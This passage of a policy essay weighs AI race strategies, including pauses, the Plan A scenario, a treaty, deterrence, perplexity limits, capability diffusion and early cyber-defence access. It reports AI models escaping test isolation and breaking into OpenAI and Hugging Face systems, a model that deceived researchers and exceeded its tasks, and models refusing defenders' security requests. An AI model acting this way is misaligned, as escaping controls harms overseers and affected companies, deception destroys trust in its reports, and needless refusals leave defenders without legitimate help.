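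METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both. The replacement argument is most relevant to promises to halt, because a company that halts alone is most likely to lose its place. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Two months after the comparison, Anthropic released version 3.0 together with its warning about less responsible developers.

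### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence that a leading company can hold back without losing its lead. That summer, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

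OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also required new monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

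The following month, OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October after launching GPT-6 Astra in early September. The new model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

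OpenAI seems to have meant this as more than a single exception. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

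OpenAI also stood to benefit from these decisions, though. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, and OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. A company could hold back a faulty model for these reasons and still refuse to slow down if that meant losing its lead.

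A company that withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos earlier in 2026, loses revenue, users and attention, but it can still use the model for its own research, so the model still counts towards its lead. The August pause in training was therefore probably the bigger concession, although two weeks is short compared with the several-month leads most planners assume.

Customers also did not wait long for an improved model. OpenAI announced a successor in mid-November, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), roughly two to six weeks after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That gap is too short to show whether restraint hands the lead to others. A competitor that heard the news on 28 September could hardly have planned, trained and tested a new frontier model by then, so a launch in those weeks would mostly reflect earlier decisions. The competitor could have moved a launch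 forward or cut testing short, but outsiders would struggle to tell this from an ordinary launch.

### When every company makes the same argument

Every company can believe that it is the careful one. Suppose two companies are equally careful, each with a risk of 10 percent if it rushes and 4 percent if it doesn't. Each wrongly believes that the other's risk is 25 percent, and that rushing would raise its own chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent. Each therefore calculates a total risk of 13 percent if it rushes and 14.5 percent if it is careful. So both rush, and the actual risk is 10 percent whoever wins, instead of the 4 percent it would have been if both had been careful.

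Defenders of the argument can answer that this is a reason for an agreement, which one company can't produce by slowing down alone. That seems right, but a company that races while it waits for an agreement should at least work hard to get one and specify the terms it would accept.

OpenAI has promised to advocate for international ways of deciding when AI development should slow or stop, even at the cost of slower progress. But as Constantin pointed out, Altman and Brockman didn't specify in OpenAI's November proposal where the first limit should be, who would check that companies were following the rules, or what would happen to a company that broke them. Although they see dangers in competition, they also credit it, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

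The replacement argument is also convenient for the companies that make it, because it lets them carry on doing what their investors probably want anyway. Each company relies on its own estimates of how dangerous it and its rival are and how much a slowdown would set it back. If it wants to win, it may well get all of these wrong in the same direction.

Fairly small errors in estimating risk can matter. In the worked example, rushing and caution each carry an overall risk of 12 percent. If the leader's own risk when rushing is really 15 percent rather than the 10 percent it believes, the overall risk from rushing is 16 percent, while caution stays at 12. If the rival's risk is also 15 percent rather than 20, the overall risk is 15 percent with rushing and 9.5 percent with caution. In that case, a leader that thought the decision was close would add more than five percentage points of risk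 by rushing.

Karnofsky warned of a similar bias in the Magma nearcast. The argument can be correct even when it is convenient, since some developers are less careful than others, but it would be more convincing if people with no stake in the outcome made the estimates. The marginal-risk clause is a small step toward this, because it requires OpenAI to share information to support its claim to be more careful than the competitor.

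### Withdrawing on purpose

A company could also leave the race deliberately. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer calls this "self-destruction" and says Greenblatt once called it "self-immolation", after the form of protest.

According to the replacement argument, this simply gives up the company's influence over what happens next. Clymer thinks it could also do some good. The company could move its computing power and staff to safety research. The front-runner would have one fewer competitor and might feel less pressure to hurry. Giving up its position could also ease officials' suspicion that a trailing company is only trying to catch up, because an insincere company would be unlikely to sacrifice so much.

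Clymer treats a company's position in the race as perhaps the most important consideration, in large part because of timing. A company "in the pack" of leaders can keep doing relevant safety research and acquire more computing power for it. Clymer sees no particularly good reason to think that most of the risk such a company could reduce arises around the time AI can automate AI research.

Once a reckless competitor removes people from its research process, its AI could improve much faster. If the competitor is about to do this, a company six months behind might have only a few months left to influence what happens at the frontier. Clymer suggests that the lagging company might stop all its capability work and press governments as hard as possible to intervene.

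The worked example supports the same conclusion. Suppose that a lagging company has a 10 percent chance of coming first and would pose a 10 percent risk if it did, while everyone else's risk is 20 percent. The total risk is 19 percent if the company stays in the race and 20 percent if it leaves. Leaving is worthwhile if the signal and the extra safety work reduce the others' risk by more than a twentieth, to below 19 percent. A leader with the same 10 percent risk but an 80 percent chance of coming first would raise the total from 12 to 20 percent by leaving, so it would have to reduce the others' risk by more than two fifths to make leaving worthwhile.

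But the lagging companies, which have the least to lose by withdrawing, may also be the least likely to persuade others by doing so. One commenter on Clymer's plan imagined OpenAI, then in the lead, announcing that its AI had done something extremely dangerous and shutting down. The commenter guessed there was perhaps a 15 percent chance that the other major actors would listen, and expected states to try to steal the models as fast as they could. If Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek shut down instead, the commenter thought the others would ignore it.

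Even for the leader, a 15 percent chance that the others would listen isn't much. If the danger disappeared whenever they did, the expected risk after the leader left would fall from 20 to 17 percent, well above the 12 percent from staying and rushing. But a company whose AI had just done something extremely dangerous would no longer put its own risk at 10 percent. If its estimate of its own risk rose above about 16 percent, leaving would be safer than rushing.

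The same reader wondered whether to help the company most likely to make such an announcement get ahead, which would mean more racing now to make its exit more persuasive later. Another commenter thought that a company should spend all its remaining assets on safety research, lobbying for regulation or similar work rather than shut down entirely. A lagging company could do that even if nobody paid attention to its departure.

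## The view that rivals must be bound before anyone slows much

If other companies would ignore a competitor that left the race, they might also ignore one that slowed down. Supporters of a binding agreement conclude that the plan must include followers and rival states from the start. They don't think any company is far enough ahead to make very powerful AI safe before somebody catches up.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made this case in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He is concerned about superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at practically everything. He thinks making it safe will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans did all the research. One reason is that a misaligned AI that understands its situation may behave well until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on finding each problem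 in testing and fixing it. They may also have to stop several times, and those delays add up.

A single company's lead looks short by comparison. In the earlier example, a six-month lead allowed 40 months' worth of safety work. That is a third of a decade's work, and the 40-month figure was probably an overestimate.

The gap between countries isn't much longer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but no one else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. On these rough figures, including China makes the pause about four times as long, and a longer pause would need nearly everyone to take part.

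### Plan A, step by step

The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a recommendation in the form of a story, and it resembles the Plan A in Greenblatt's ranking. According to the project's announcement, the American and Chinese governments in the story step in and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes America makes only good choices. Everyone else acts as they plausibly would, which includes cheating when they would gain from it.

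The plan starts with a deal between the US and China. In the late 2020s, a run of alarming AI systems convinces the US government that it can't control the situation while the race continues, and the President proposes joint regulation. China shares some of the same fears, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would improve its position.

The two governments then pause new training runs and look for the world's AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries can watch new production. Most existing chips sit in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records help inspectors find the rest. Alexander reports an estimate that the search would find 98.5 percent of the chips. They go into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring technology would take another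 year or two to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build the models. Each government regulates its own companies, and other governments can check what it is doing. Companies must publish nearly all their research, including algorithms, code and experiments, though customers' conversations stay private.

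In the mid-2030s, the countries pause again, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They have huge numbers of these systems work on alignment. The systems may not be trustworthy yet, so they stay in secured data centers, where AI from other companies and countries monitors them and reports anything suspicious to people. Governments move on to superintelligence only when they are very confident that they have solved alignment. If that takes longer than expected, the pause can continue indefinitely.

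The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers every alternative worse.

### Why Plan A lets followers catch up

Each month added to Magma's lead over a rival gives it another month for safety work. In Plan A, that time comes from the agreement, so the leader doesn't need to stay ahead, and the AI Futures Project wants other companies and countries to catch up.

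One reason is that, in Kokotajlo's view, it would be terrible if a few chief executives or one president controlled all the most capable AI. If many companies in many countries have similar systems, customers can switch providers and no government can easily dominate the rest. Followers also have more reason to sign a deal that lets them catch up than one that keeps them behind.

Openness is also meant to weaken the motive to race. Suppose a company could make its AI more capable by having it reason in a form that people can't read. Today it might do so for fear that a competitor will do it first. If it had to publish the method immediately, it would give up a useful safety check for an advantage that everyone else would soon share. It could also see that its competitors weren't secretly working on the same thing.

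The drawback is that the leader has no fallback if a deal collapses after its rivals have caught up. A company that is a year ahead can still pause alone for a few months, but no company can do so when ten are level. The companies would also move faster than before if, as Kokotajlo expects, the world has 10 or even 100 times as much computing power by then.

The AI Futures Project therefore wants the new data centers to be easy to destroy. In *AI 2040*, China builds its new data centers in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, America and Canada will try to seize the Chinese sites, and China will destroy its chips there to keep America from getting them. China can also destroy the American chips in Mongolia. This is meant to return everyone to roughly where they were before the deal, though the research published in the meantime will stay public.

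Kokotajlo also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One option is to require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power for customers and 20 percent for research. According to Rodriguez and Cox, his reason is that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the American companies all have to be bound at the same time, but they can slow down before China signs an agreement.

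### A treaty that would stop the frontier

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They think nobody knows how to align such a system, including any regulator who might have to approve one.

The treaty's main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban is strict even by the standards of 2025, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using existing AI.

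A council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Other countries would join because they had come to understand the danger, because they wanted security and access to AI, or because of sanctions. If a project outside the agreement still seemed to be heading for superintelligence, the members would disrupt it.

Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. They also expect the treaty to hold back useful technology, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They consider all this better than even a 10 percent chance of extinction.

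The AI Futures Project treats a halt like this as a serious alternative to Plan A, and one of its members wrote that it might be better. A halt avoids having to control millions of expert-level AI systems that may be misaligned, but it has to last much longer, because people would have far less help from AI with the research. The choice depends largely on whether controlling those systems or sustaining the longer halt is more likely to fail.

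Alexander doubts that a deal can last that long. The American and Russian START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project could also use the time to advance. The AI Futures Project calculates that under Plan A, a government with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress, which is a reason to finish before then.

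### Open weights and better algorithms

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project recommends that developers share their algorithms but not the weights of frontier models, because a secret project could use the weights to speed up its own research and anyone could remove the models' safeguards. People everywhere could still use the models through monitored data centers. A publisher of open-weight models would have to stop releasing the weights of its newest models, but it would get everyone else's algorithms.

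The treaty's training limit would stop new open-weight models at the frontier, since nobody could legally train them. It couldn't do much about models already in circulation, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. People who have copies could keep trying to improve them on chips that inspectors hadn't found.

Better algorithms are a problem for both plans, because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a run of 10²³ FLOP could produce what takes 10²⁴ today. Governments that can count chips still can't take back an algorithm once researchers know it. Once a university could afford to train a dangerous system, inspecting large data centers would no longer be enough.

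Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates have typically been too high. So a limit on computing power may allow more capable AI than outsiders expect.

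Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. The AI Futures Project would let research continue but have regulators steer companies toward improvements that come from using more chips, and ban especially dangerous lines of work. It guesses that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full openness, compared with 14 percent if researchers worked and lived in sealed data centers. It accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and thinks outside experts need to see the research to catch regulators' mistakes.

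### Cheating, slow regulators and collapse

Many readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected to this openness. One argued that researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A would have them publish it. That reader wanted criminal penalties for spreading such ideas, as governments restrict knowledge about nuclear weapons. A member of the project replied that this would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy wouldn't stop the two governments, since each would know the method and could use it without telling the other.

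Another critic doubted that regulators could keep up and gave a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and its models seem to get subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that an ocean data center is harming fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, other companies have copied the technique. A month later, there are signs that the technique makes models more prone to scheming, but the President is busy with a war and an environmental conference. The critic guessed that this kind of regulation would slow progress by at most a factor of two.

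That critic would rather destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement wouldn't immediately restart the race. The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would matter far more if all other chips had been destroyed. The critic answered that chips tend to wear out after about five years, and that spies would probably find the secret project anyway.

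The point about slow regulators is serious because openness alone can't slow algorithmic progress enough. According to another commenter, one of the scenario's co-authors conceded on a podcast that most of that slowdown has to come from regulation. Openness leaves some incentives for research in place, since a company that publishes a discovery may still profit from using it first, and researchers often like to publish.

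The politics may be harder than the inspections. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that an American president can't simply order all this, because private companies own the data centers, Congress controls the money, courts protect property and the Senate has to consent to treaties. China is good at building things and directing companies, but Friedman thinks it is much less suited to independent audits and radical openness. The AI Futures Project's partial answer is that it set out to describe a good outcome and assumed America would show good judgement. That is fair for a vision of the future, but it leaves out the most difficult step.

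Governments that want a deal still have to agree on what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes Plan A's openness but objects that it has no actual decision procedures. Even if inspectors establish exactly what a company is training, the two countries may disagree on whether it is too dangerous. Séb Krier complained of almost the opposite, that a small elite would decide which research to permit. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project answers that American and Chinese regulators would coordinate with no global planner above them, and that the public could see the evidence behind each ban. This would help prevent abuse of power, but it doesn't settle what happens when the regulators disagree.

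### Enforcement by threat

States might restrain each other without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a government that saw a rival building AI capable of dominating it would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centers if necessary. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that the threat already exists, and that governments should make it more stable by being clear about what would provoke an attack and by building data centers away from cities.

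If they are right, a leader that races for dominance may lose its lead to an attack. Hiding its progress could also be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival state would suffer a loss of 100 if the leader achieved dominance, and that sabotage would halve the chance of dominance but cause the state a loss of 30. If the state thinks the chance is 20 percent, its expected loss is 20 if it waits and 40 if it attacks. If it thinks the chance is 70 percent, the figures are 70 and 65. Attacking gives the smaller expected loss whenever the state puts the chance above 60 percent.

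A leader that has quietly paused may have only a 20 percent chance of achieving dominance, but a rival that can't see the pause may guess 70 percent and attack. Letting inspectors in could prevent the attack. Unfortunately, a leader close to dominance benefits from hiding its progress, because a rival that still guesses 20 percent won't attack.

Envisioning's *Mutually Assured Compute*, a glossary entry on this kind of deterrence, also raises the problem of hidden projects. A government might accept an attack if it expected to finish first anyway, and the threat could lead rivals to race in secret instead of stopping. The threshold for an attack is also vague. The use of a nuclear weapon is obvious, but AI may reach superintelligence through many small improvements, none of which would seem to justify a war.

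Sabotage also does little about followers. An attack on the leader's data centers might delay it by a year, but the second-place company would then be ahead, and the attacker would have to decide whether to attack that one too. The attack also would not destroy weights or algorithms that others had already copied. Scher and colleagues keep disruption as a backup for a treaty, which seems more workable because the treaty's members would at least have agreed on what they were trying to prevent.

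### An agreement among companies

Companies could also try to bind each other without waiting for a treaty. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each company would promise not to pass a given level of capability until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

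The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a sentence and has to predict the next three words. It gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

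Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. But he argues that it would be a poor limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stop pretraining at the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at writing code or doing research, without changing its official score. Kaplan warns that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

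Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress such a limit would not cover. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. A year's progress at the current rate would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34. But companies that couldn't improve their pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else, so the real delay could be shorter.

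However, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the measure is much better than computing power alone because it captures gains in efficiency. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although they give competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. If others did the same, a leader would have a better idea of the size of its lead, which would be useful even if nobody agreed to a limit.

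The limits would bind only if every developer that could pass them while they were in force joined. If the leading American companies stopped at today's frontier for a year and the nearest Chinese company was six months behind, the Chinese company would catch up halfway through and could spend the other six months pulling ahead. The American companies would have to keep their agreement shorter than six months or get their government's help in persuading China to join. The agreement would also need rules about releases, because a member could publish the weights of a model exactly at the limit without breaking its promise, and anyone who downloaded the model could train it further.

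## The view that capabilities will spread and the lead should go to defence

Some people expect somebody to publish a dangerous model eventually, whatever the leading companies and their governments agree. They don't think a leader can prevent this by racing or by slowing down. But the leader sees a dangerous capability months before most people can use it. If it warns others in time, they can fix their software, stockpile medical supplies or prepare in other ways. The lead is then worth roughly as much as the preparation people manage before the followers catch up.

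Disclosure is much more valuable if the main use of a lead is to warn society, because a company that keeps quiet then wastes its lead. A company that wants to use its lead for its own safety work has some reason to keep quiet, since a warning may also spur on its competitors.

### Why cheaper copies follow

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) built an early model of how capabilities spread. They start from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost fell because chips did more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation.

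In Pilz and colleagues' model, an investment of *i* dollars buys a performance of *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). The function *f*ₕ turns dollars into computation and depends on the hardware, while *f*ₐ turns computation into performance and depends on the algorithms. As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. They call this the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect. The same progress causes both effects, so the leader can keep improving while others reach the level it has already passed.

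They cite estimates that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends would cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If costs fell this fast for a capability that takes $100 million to reach today, a company with $10 million could reach it in about 22 months. By then, the leader's $100 million would buy what costs $1 billion now. A hobbyist with $100,000 would have to wait nearly five and a half years.

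But if the smaller company publishes its weights, the hobbyist also gets the capability after 22 months, and only needs hardware that can run the model. In this example, the hobbyist gets it more than three and a half years earlier because of one release. Pilz and colleagues point out that such a release cannot be undone. Theft of a leader's weights could have a similar effect.

The leader can widen the gap by spending more or by keeping its algorithms secret, but followers can close it where performance hits a ceiling. For example, computers have recognised more than 99 percent of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader isn't worth much. With such a ceiling, defenders could no longer count on having a much better model than the attackers, though the leader might still have enough computing power to run many more copies.

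The leader may also fail to notice the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after many people have access to the model, which would mean the lead had given no warning of them.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner proposed calling the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen society's defences in advance.

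Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and building in safeguards. Toner is open to all three measures but thinks preventing the spread indefinitely is the wrong goal. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to keep one particular capability from everybody, such as help with hacking a power grid, it has to watch smaller and smaller ones. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

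Toner imagines a world in which nuclear weapons need less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anybody with a large plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that real nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, but the controls still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

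Toner suggests using the buffer in cybersecurity to help the operators of power grids and other infrastructure rework their security, build defensive tools with the best available models, and plan for recovery after a major attack. The suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. Many of the measures don't need AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already urged more work on adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), defining it as reducing the expected harm from a given spread of a given capability. They thought controlling who develops AI would become less feasible as the number of developers grew.

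Better forecasting can make the buffer start earlier, and delays in open release can make it end later. So Toner does want some restraint, as long as its purpose is to gain time and people use that time.

A slowdown by the leader, however, can shorten the buffer. If the leader would discover a dangerous capability in January and an open-weight model would have it in September, society gets eight months' notice. If the leader slows its research by three months and the follower doesn't, the discovery comes in April and society gets only five months. A company that keeps developing at full speed but holds back the finished model doesn't shorten the buffer. So people who want the lead to go to defence may welcome a delayed release but regret delayed research, at least if the follower wouldn't also slow down.

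Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, infrastructure operators could find it very hard to overhaul their security, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Openness as a safeguard

Some people think open release makes the world safer even without a delay. One argument is that it prevents a few companies from controlling the most powerful technology. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom took this benefit seriously and judged the short-term effects of openness mostly good. But he worried that openness about science and source code would tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives, so that a developer might be unable to win while using any safety method that slowed it down. This would be a serious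 problem for a plan like Magma's, because openness would use up the months that the leader meant to spend on safety.

A second argument is that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. The letter also reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from its author's team.

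These refusals are hard to avoid, because a defender looking for vulnerabilities asks for much the same help as an attacker would. A company that offers a model over the internet has to either trust the user's explanation or turn some defenders away. With open weights, defenders don't need permission. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, another DeepLearning.AI letter, argues more broadly that openness "casts sunlight on technology" and makes it safer. It also accuses the providers of closed models of lobbying to hamstring their open-weight competitors.

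The main reply is that attackers don't need permission to use open weights either, and that nobody can recall the weights if the release was a mistake. The provider of a closed model can add safeguards after the first reports of misuse and cut off the people responsible. Pilz and colleagues accept that outside scrutiny is valuable, but cite a suggestion that structured access could provide much of it by letting researchers study a model under controlled conditions without having its weights.

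Attackers also have an advantage when both sides have the same tools, because an attacker can succeed by finding one organisation that hasn't updated its software, whereas defenders have to get everybody to update. Publishing a model has only a limited benefit for the balance of power, because companies with more chips can still run far more copies of it than anyone else can.

Open weights seem to help defenders most when defenders get them first and can fix things quickly. In 2026, an American company and a Chinese company each gave defenders early access to a model with advanced cyber skills, but for very different lengths of time.

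### What Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It instead gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could, on its own, build sophisticated exploits (attacks that use software flaws) from start to finish. It explains that Anthropic expected many other models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. In Toner's terms, Anthropic was trying to use an adaptation buffer.

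Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. Checking, reporting and fixing flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of improving software security.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects by that date. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts only 97 of these, about 6 percent, as confirmed fixed. It also says that less than 1 percent of the 10,000 vulnerabilities found have been fixed, but this is misleading because the 10,000 include flaws in partners' software, while the 97 leave out fixes the partners made themselves.

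Checking the flaws takes a lot of work too. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports that a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. People had confirmed 1,726 of them as real, and 1,094 of those as high or critical. Somebody has to do this sorting before a maintainer can sensibly decide what to fix first.

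If maintainers had kept fixing flaws at the average rate of those first six weeks, they would have fixed about 300 of the 1,596 by late August, or one in five. The true figure may well be higher, because many maintainers had only just received their reports in May. But even if a leader uses its head start to find flaws ten times as fast, that won't help much if maintainers can fix them only at the old speed.

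Schneier, a security expert, was much less impressed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic did have a commercial interest in the programme, which showed potential customers how capable the new model was and supported the case for letting companies like Anthropic decide who gets access. jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, did a lot of good, but is uneasy that both companies later sold them as products. Commercial motives don't make a vulnerability any less real, but they are a good reason to want independent counts of what the partners found and fixed.

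### GLM-5.3 arrives

On 14 August, a little over four months after the Mythos announcement, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Until then, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards.

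Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), 1,097 were of medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. The model also beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, though it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. If Glasswing covered many of the same projects, defenders had left many flaws for a follower to find.

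Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter them almost without restriction. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary precaution with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai's partners got two weeks of early access, while Anthropic's had already had more than four months and still had a model that the public couldn't freely download.

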